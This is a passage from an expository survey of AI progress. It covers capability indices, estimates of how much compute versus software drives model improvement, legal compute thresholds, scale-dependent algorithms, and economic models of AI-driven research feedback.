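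Epoch AI uses an updated version of this method for its Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

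A single number for a model's overall capability leaves out some specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than this number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, though, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average.

### From capability to compute

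To relate capability to training compute F, Ho and his co-authors use

C = k × ln F + b

where k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7 (an e-fold), and b measures the quality of the software. As in chess, compute and software have improved together, so a line through all the models would credit compute with some of the software's gains. The team therefore estimated k from models that share the same software. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with one recipe, and the capability gained from the smaller sizes to the larger ones gives k directly. The estimates were 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. These are in the units of the original scale, on which GPT-5 is 0.56 above GPT-4.5.

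With k fixed, the formula gives b for every model whose compute is known. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 to capability each year. Software adds about 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues observed at the frontier. By these figures, compute accounted for slightly less than half of the progress.

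The estimate of k rests on twelve models from one company, and small changes in k greatly change the estimate of software progress. That estimate is 4× a year using Llama 2 alone and 20× using Llama 3.1 alone. The full range is 1× to 50×. The team can't explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little from extra compute. When they ignored model families and fitted one line through all the models, k rose to 0.22 and estimated software progress at the frontier fell to 2.7× a year.

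### What fivefold growth should add in ECI points

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the slope at about 6.5 ECI points per e-fold of training compute. The gains from more compute are then

- tenfold: 6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15 points
- fivefold: 6.5 × ln 5 ≈ 10.5 points

If the rule of thumb from the index's launch holds, 15 points correspond to three doublings of the time horizon, or tasks eight times as long.

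The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which starts from April 2024, put the rise at about 15. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would account for 10.5 of those points, leaving about 4 for everything else. Software that made compute 1.9 times as effective each year would be enough to account for the rest.

That is probably too little. Cunningham and his co-authors took the 6.5 from a regression across models, which has the same problem as Ho's line through all the models. Ho's slope within families was about 25% lower than the slope across all models, and the Llama 3.1 slope was nearly 50% lower. Reducing 6.5 in the same proportions gives roughly 5.0 and 3.5. The table shows what each slope implies if the frontier rises 14.5 points a year.

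| ECI points per e-fold | Points a year from 5× compute | Points left over | Software progress needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 1.9× a year |
| 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 3.6× a year |
| 3.5 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 13× a year |

All three rows depend on the assumptions that the training compute of leading models grew fivefold a year and that better software multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. They also count all the remaining improvement as software progress, although reasoning models use more compute when they answer. That last assumption is hard to defend, since models without reasoning training have improved less than half as fast.

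The formula also gives implausible results for the years before reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. A slope of 6.5 predicts a rise of 10.5 from compute alone, so software would have had to get worse. A slope of 5.0 attributes all 8 points to compute, which would mean software contributed nothing, and that isn't believable either. The early scores are very uncertain, especially before 2023, so the problem may be in the data.

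The acceleration from 8 to 15 points a year is also less certain than it looks. Ho and colleagues searched for changes in the trend with a program, which found a 1.95-fold acceleration in 2024. When they ran the same kind of search on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly found one 38% of the time on average.

### When laboratories differ in software quality

Most estimates of software progress assume that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is plainly false and that differences between developers can distort the results in either direction. He criticizes a 2024 study by Ho and others, which estimated that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year.

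The bias arises because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their software is. Suppose the laboratories with the best software also train the largest models. A regression would then attribute too much of those models' performance to their size and underestimate software progress. Suppose instead that Anthropic has much better software than xAI and can release the leading model after a modest training run. Anthropic has little reason to pay for a bigger run, while xAI has to use far more compute to keep up. Large models then perform poorly for their size, so the regression underestimates the effect of compute and attributes too much of the improvement over time to software.

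Whitfill proves that the direction of the error depends on whether better software tends to be used in larger or smaller training runs. He also simulated the effect, using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much variation in software quality he assumed, and he advises against taking them too seriously.

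There is some evidence that the real error is large. In controlled experiments, where the software stays the same, the exponent that describes how quickly a model improves with more data is about 0.37. The 2024 study's regression put it at 0.04. The estimated rate of software progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill's first guess is that the study overstated the rate about ninefold. Dividing the logarithm of the threefold yearly gain by nine leaves

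e^(ln 3 / 9) ≈ 1.13

or 13% a year. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, because the experiments and the regression differ in many other ways. The 2024 study had itself put the gap down to the scale of the models in its data.

In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, Anson Ho conceded that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his paper. He still thinks rapid software progress is likely because several methods support that conclusion. His best guess, counting all training compute including RL, is that software progress is 10× a year. He gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. The source of these gains is also disputed, and better data may have contributed more than better algorithms.

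Estimating k within Llama families, as Ho's 2025 paper does, removes part of the problem because the models in a family share their software. But the paper applies Meta's slope to every other developer, and when the lead passes from one company to another, some of the rise in b may reflect the change of company. The slope of 6.5 ECI points lacks even this partial correction. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where something unrelated to software quality changed a developer's compute.

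### Measuring each developer's advantage

Another way to deal with differences between laboratories is to estimate them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Neil Thompson also co-wrote the regressions of chess and Go ratings on computing power. Those had a single explanatory variable, while the new study adds the release date and the developer:

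ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, corrected for guessing. C is training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 and would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

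Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. The developer explains 14%, and progress shared by the whole field about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Compute doesn't explain more partly because most entries come from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, where 211 base models appear in 770 adapted versions. The researchers usually assigned each version its base model's compute, so compute can't explain why one version of a base model outscores another. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation.

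Efficiency varies widely even among models from the same company. After adjusting for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Two models from the same company and period, trained with the same compute, could therefore score about 35% and 65%. This makes it hard to forecast a particular model's score from its compute, even when the developer is known.

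The differences between companies are similarly large. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute and Microsoft 60 times as much. Much of Microsoft's advantage probably comes from its small Phi models, which learned from text written by other language models. The compute used to train and run those models isn't counted in Phi's total. The study also found that the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period. That model was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training it to imitate the original. The compute used to train the original isn't counted either.

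### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. The best model of the first period was Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30.2%, and the best of the last was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. The regression divides the improvement, in log-odds, as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
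| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| Differences specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.

The figure of 2.9 for compute's contribution assumes that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. OpenAI has never published the model's training compute. For 16 models whose developers don't disclose enough to calculate their compute, Mertens and colleagues relied on LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of closed models. Its figure for GPT-4.5 would be eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, compute's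 contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.2.

The slope is also smaller for large models. When the researchers fitted the regression to only the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. With that slope and Grok 4's compute, compute would contribute 0.47 × 2.8 ≈ 1.3, or about half of the total gain. This rough estimate agrees with the slightly less than half calculated from Ho's Llama slope.

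Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier. That conclusion seems sound up to early 2025, but the estimate of 80% to 90% is probably too high. The researchers also excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use when they answer. Including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

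### GPT-5 and the compute that the totals leave out

Reasoning models provide the clearest failures of prediction from training compute. GPT-5, from August 2025, beat GPT-4.5, from February, despite probably using less training compute. With k at 0.168, the gap of 0.56 between them on Ho's original scale, with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, is worth

e^(0.56 / 0.168) ≈ 28

times as much compute.

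Software progress at 6× a year would account for a factor of just over two in five months. Much of the rest probably comes from reasoning. GPT-4.5 answers directly, while GPT-5 can reason first, and a training total doesn't include the compute used for that reasoning. The total also leaves out the experiments that led to the final training method. Compute used for earlier models can also matter if developers train new models on the earlier models' output. Ho and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, partly on answers from GPT-4.5.

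GPT-4.5 may simply have been inefficient, as the regression by Mertens and colleagues suggests, but comparing GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4 gives a similar result. Both are reasoning models. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth as much training compute. Based on compute alone, GPT-5 should have scored 0.27 below Grok 4, but it scored 0.14 above. The error of 0.41 equals about nine months of progress at the frontier.

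Checking such forecasts has become harder because the companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 don't disclose their training compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that little compute data has been available since 2024, and ask companies to publish their figures, including compute for training after pretraining. They report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7. At 6.5 points per e-fold, 17% more training compute would produce that gain, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the newer model used more compute, the same amount or less.

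### Laws that use compute as a proxy

Some governments use training compute in law as a sign of capability. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to publish safety information if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million.

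Both laws cover RL. California's act explicitly adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original training run. The EU act counts cumulative training compute, which according to its preamble includes work to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds RL worth 3.75% of that, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, the total is 9.3 × 10²⁴ and the model stays below the EU threshold. If RL takes as much compute as pretraining, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. Neither threshold counts the compute used when the model answers customers' questions.

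Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticised legal thresholds on training compute in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. Small models regularly overtake larger ones, and better data, training on other models' output and extra compute when the model is used can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. A fixed threshold therefore soon stops reflecting the risks lawmakers care about. She recommends thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

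Later evidence mostly supports her view on prediction. The 41-fold spread in efficiency within companies is wider than the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that that year's gains had come largely without larger training runs, and that this had important implications for governance.

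Hardware and software progress also change what a fixed threshold covers, in opposite directions. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million. Four more years of hardware progress at the recent rate would cut that to about $4 million, so many more developers could afford to cross the threshold. If software progress is 3× a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, and models that have it will start to fall below the threshold.

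AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 by arguing that they only have to select models for closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, when the model can't yet be tested, and most developers are so far below the threshold that the rule places no burden on them. In the sample collected by Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. A threshold can separate groups that far apart even if it can't rank the models near the top. Evaluations after training can then determine which of the selected models are dangerous.

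Using a compute threshold to select models for testing is reasonable even though compute predicts capability imprecisely, as long as a model selected by mistake faces only some extra testing. The threshold works less well for dangerous models that fall below it, since they may go untested. The EU act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. California's act gives no agency a similar power over individual models, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

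## From LSTM to Transformer: whether research effort or compute produces better algorithms

Regressions of benchmark scores on compute estimate the rate of software progress but not its source. If that progress comes mainly from researchers' work, it could continue on existing chips. It might instead depend on growing compute, either because researchers need compute to test their ideas or because the best ideas improve results only in large training runs. In that case, some of the progress that the regressions attribute to software is partly due to compute.

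### The 2018 case for research effort

In October 2017 Stanford University opened DAWNBench, a contest for the fastest and cheapest ways to train neural networks. One task was to classify photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet. The baseline entry took 10 days and $1,112 to train. Less than a year later, a team from fast.ai, a small research and teaching group, trained its entry in 18 minutes for $35.

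The fast.ai team's run was 800 times as fast as the baseline. The baseline used eight K80 GPUs, or 1,920 GPU-hours, and the fast.ai team used 128 newer V100s, or 38 GPU-hours. Using more chips accounts for a factor of 16, and a better chip and better software together account for the other factor of 50. The saving in money is a little overstated, because only the $35 figure assumes discounted cloud machines, not the $1,112 one.

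Training also got faster on unchanged hardware. Training time fell from 15 hours to 3 in four months on a cloud machine with eight V100s, and from 12.5 hours to 2.7 on one of Google's TPU devices. Researchers already knew the techniques behind these gains, such as starting with small images and enlarging them during training, but somebody had to take the time to program them. This suggested to some observers in 2018 that research and engineering effort limited AI progress more than compute did. They reasoned that researchers short of compute would surely have adopted techniques that cut training time by four fifths, and would have stopped choosing training settings by trying every combination, since more efficient search methods existed.

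Others answered that much of the gain came from adapting software to new chips. The V100 has special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, but the 15-hour entry used 32-bit numbers. Switching to 16-bit should alone make training more than five times as fast, so the fivefold gain may only reflect programmers starting to use those circuits. Existing software is poorly adapted to each new chip, as it was in chess. The TPU result is harder to explain this way, because that software used 16-bit numbers from the start. Some of its gain probably came from tidying up code written for other machines, but the last factor of two came from the fast.ai team's ideas about image sizes and learning rates.

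ImageNet was also a poor task for settling the question. By 2018 it needed about a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo's compute, so researchers working on it could have had compute to spare while those working on the hardest problems didn't have enough.

### LSTMs and Transformers trained side by side

A more direct test is to train old and new designs at several scales and see how the gap between them changes. Until about 2017, most neural language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size memory. The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, compares each token directly with the earlier ones.

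Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text. These are tiny models, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s. The measure was loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. They fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute C:

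- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The Transformer has the larger exponent, so it improves faster as compute grows. To match it, the LSTM's compute must grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067 ≈ 1.39. A tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore requires about a 24-fold increase in the LSTM's, which raises the ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute by a factor of 2.4.

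A Transformer needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, and the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, a Transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the LSTM needs 29 times as much. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discussed in February 2026, gave these ratios as 6.3 and 26. In both versions, the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Christiano had wanted to measure this kind of scale-dependent improvement in chess.

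Most other changes didn't behave like this. The team also trained an older version of the Transformer without four later refinements, such as a newer way of encoding word order. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. Each refinement cut the compute needed by less than half, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the Transformer's own, predicts a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM at small scale, but the actual combined saving was only 7.9-fold. In KataGo, the product of the separate gains was too small, so multiplying individual savings can either overestimate or underestimate the combined saving.

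The team found one other scale-dependent improvement, this time by calculation. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs, but the waste grows as runs get larger.

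Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's advice | 352× |
| Chinchilla's correction to that advice | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for

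ln(352 × 3.7) / ln 3,360 = 7.17 / 8.12 ≈ 88%

of the total. In a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together might save a factor of 20, which is less than the 32 that Moore's law would supply in ten years.

### How growing compute can look like better software

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains the consequence with a hypothetical history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). In it, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. Suppose the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. The usual way of measuring software progress would then show a tenfold improvement over those seven years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm after the switch.

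The measured rate also depends on which old algorithm is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

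The research organisation Forethought calculates how much this matters in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using figures from the paper's earlier version. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about half as much progress on a logarithmic scale, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7.

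This changes how much of the progress can be credited to compute. If software improves 3× a year and training compute grows 5×, compute supplies 59% of the growth in effective compute. But if half of the software gain also needed growing compute, about 80% of the total depended on it. The extra 20% needed both new ideas, such as the Transformer, and larger training runs, so any rule for dividing it between them is a convention, as it was in chess.

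Compute can also help researchers recognise a good idea. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not scarce, and its value became clear only as models grew. In experiments by Josephson's team, three refinements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed for a 165-million-parameter model by a factor of 3.5. The Transformer is usually credited with a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

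Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though researchers now run fewer experiments at full frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects and far more than an independent researcher can get.

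DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, offers some evidence for both sides. US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, compared with 30.8 million on the more powerful H100s for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Research effort evidently replaced a good deal of compute. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques, such as its version of mixture of experts, work best in large models, so a group with very little compute could not have gained as much from them.

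The history may also reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows too. They then point out that researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs precisely because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped, the same people would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, and past progress at fixed compute would be too pessimistic a guide.

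One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its designers thought it would also have to restrict algorithm research, because better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Forethought argues that if much of that progress depends on larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

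### Long extrapolation and better data

The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 88% figure rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The Elo laws for StarPilot and Craftax overestimated performance when extrapolated across only two. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter either way, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×, though the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

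The team may have understated scale dependence by counting mixture of experts as a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites one study that found a 7× saving at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰, with the saving still growing in both. So the direction of the result is fairly believable, but the 3,360 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The experiments also held data fixed, which is a bigger gap. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, material written by experts and text generated by other models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. He also observes that capabilities kept improving from early 2025 to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains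 this more easily than algorithms that need larger runs. But the effect of better data can also depend on scale. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helped small training runs but hurt those with enough compute.

Byrnes gives data a large role as well. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the correction of its settings, better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. Fitting software to particular chips also saves money, but only until the chips are fully used. These savings are easy to count twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, buys more of them, drops to 40% because of communication delays, and then improves its software until it is back at 60%. Its engineers might report a 1.5-fold software gain, but an outsider who has already counted the additional chips should not count that gain again.

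As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to the same average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. He suggests this breakdown of the 600-fold saving:

| Source | Factor | Share of the saving (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
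| Better use of the chips | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend of 30% a year for seven years. Byrnes picked the other figures to show that his account could produce a total of 600, and he stresses that he has never trained a language model. A real measurement would require training nanochat on GPT-2's original data and GPT-2 on nanochat's data.

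### Estimates of the overall rate

Gundlach and colleagues' total works out at 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, well below Ho's best guess of about 10× a year. Ho's figure also covers better data and everything done after pretraining, and he credits the first reasoning models alone with a gain of roughly 10× on some benchmarks. But he is uneasy about his estimate. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different.

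One common way to estimate algorithmic progress is to find models with similar scores and measure how quickly the compute used to train them falls. With few models, this can produce absurd results. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were released a month apart with a fivefold difference in training compute, which would imply a saving of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year. A less extreme comparison uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. From models like these, Ho gets a rate of 2× to 5× a year. His case for rapid progress is that several weak methods all give a rate of several times a year, but most of them rely on the same scarce data, so they could share the same errors.

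### Researchers and experiment compute

Laboratories use compute both for final training runs and to train many other models that test ideas. An idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. Whether research effort or compute produces better algorithms therefore depends partly on how well each can replace the other in research.

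Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research as a kind of production with two inputs. They use a standard formula from economics:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and γ sets the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, so more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

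The table holds compute at 1, sets γ to 0.5 and increases only the number of researchers.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5 and compute fixed, research effort can never exceed 2, however many researchers there are. Doubling compute would almost double the effort of the thousand researchers, while doubling their number would add about 0.05%. With σ at 2, adding researchers keeps increasing effort even if compute stays fixed.

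Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If compute is a good substitute for staff, the companies should have moved strongly towards it, and they did. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.58%, which is their estimate of σ.

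But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve, and those models have been growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, measuring compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each FLOP got cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

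The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, and the staff counts include people who do no research. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments that year, although the definitions may differ.

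Cunningham and colleagues suggest better tests. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over research, part of L also comes from compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research labour becomes the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up the search for still better algorithms.

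Whether this leads to runaway progress with no new chips depends on σ. The parameter φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones, and when it is below 1, each further proportional gain is harder to find. The parameter λ (at most 1) measures how well research effort turns into discoveries. If compute and thought are substitutes, runaway progress requires φ + λ > 1, which is possible. If they are complements, experiments become the bottleneck, and runaway progress requires φ > 1. With φ > 1, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies a different limit, research tasks that only humans can do, and sets aside bottlenecks in training and experiment compute.

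Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the whole production function. They ask how strongly an improvement in algorithms feeds back into further improvements, which they write as a product of three terms:

R × E × S > 1

R, the return to research, is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. E is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and S is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e. If R × E × S exceeds 1, progress accelerates without more staff or chips, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless those inputs keep growing.

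They take both growth rates in R to be threefold a year, so R is 1. With S at 6.5, E has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and his co-authors consider that too high, but even so it gives

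E = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 9%

and a product of about 0.56. They add that E is probably rising, so this result describes the past two years better than the next two.

The answer is sensitive to the rate of software progress. At Ho's 10× a year, R becomes ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1, and the threshold for E falls to 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. But with S at 6.5, that rate doesn't fit the record, because software would add 15 ECI points a year and fivefold growth in compute another 10.5, while the frontier has been rising by about 14. The lower slope of 3.5 points, from the Llama 3.1 models, fits software progress of 10× a year and puts the threshold at 14%, above the estimate. On present evidence the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself, but not by a wide margin. Scale dependence would weaken it further, because better algorithms would then raise capability less without larger training runs.

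Compute is already starting to supply research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. This blurs the distinction between research effort and compute that the 2018 argument relied on, since a laboratory with more chips can now get more research effort as well as run more experiments. Improved models can also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips.

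It is less clear how much research this compute produces. In a test by METR that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns on their work fell much more slowly. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so it is an early indication at best.

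## Forecasts of human-level AI made from hardware trends

Long before anyone had data on what drives software progress, some researchers tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive from hardware trends alone. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, then extended the trend in computing prices until a machine could do as much. Later forecasters also considered training, spending and better algorithms. Enough time has passed to check several of the inputs to these forecasts.

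### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought AI improved about as fast as its researchers got better computers. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

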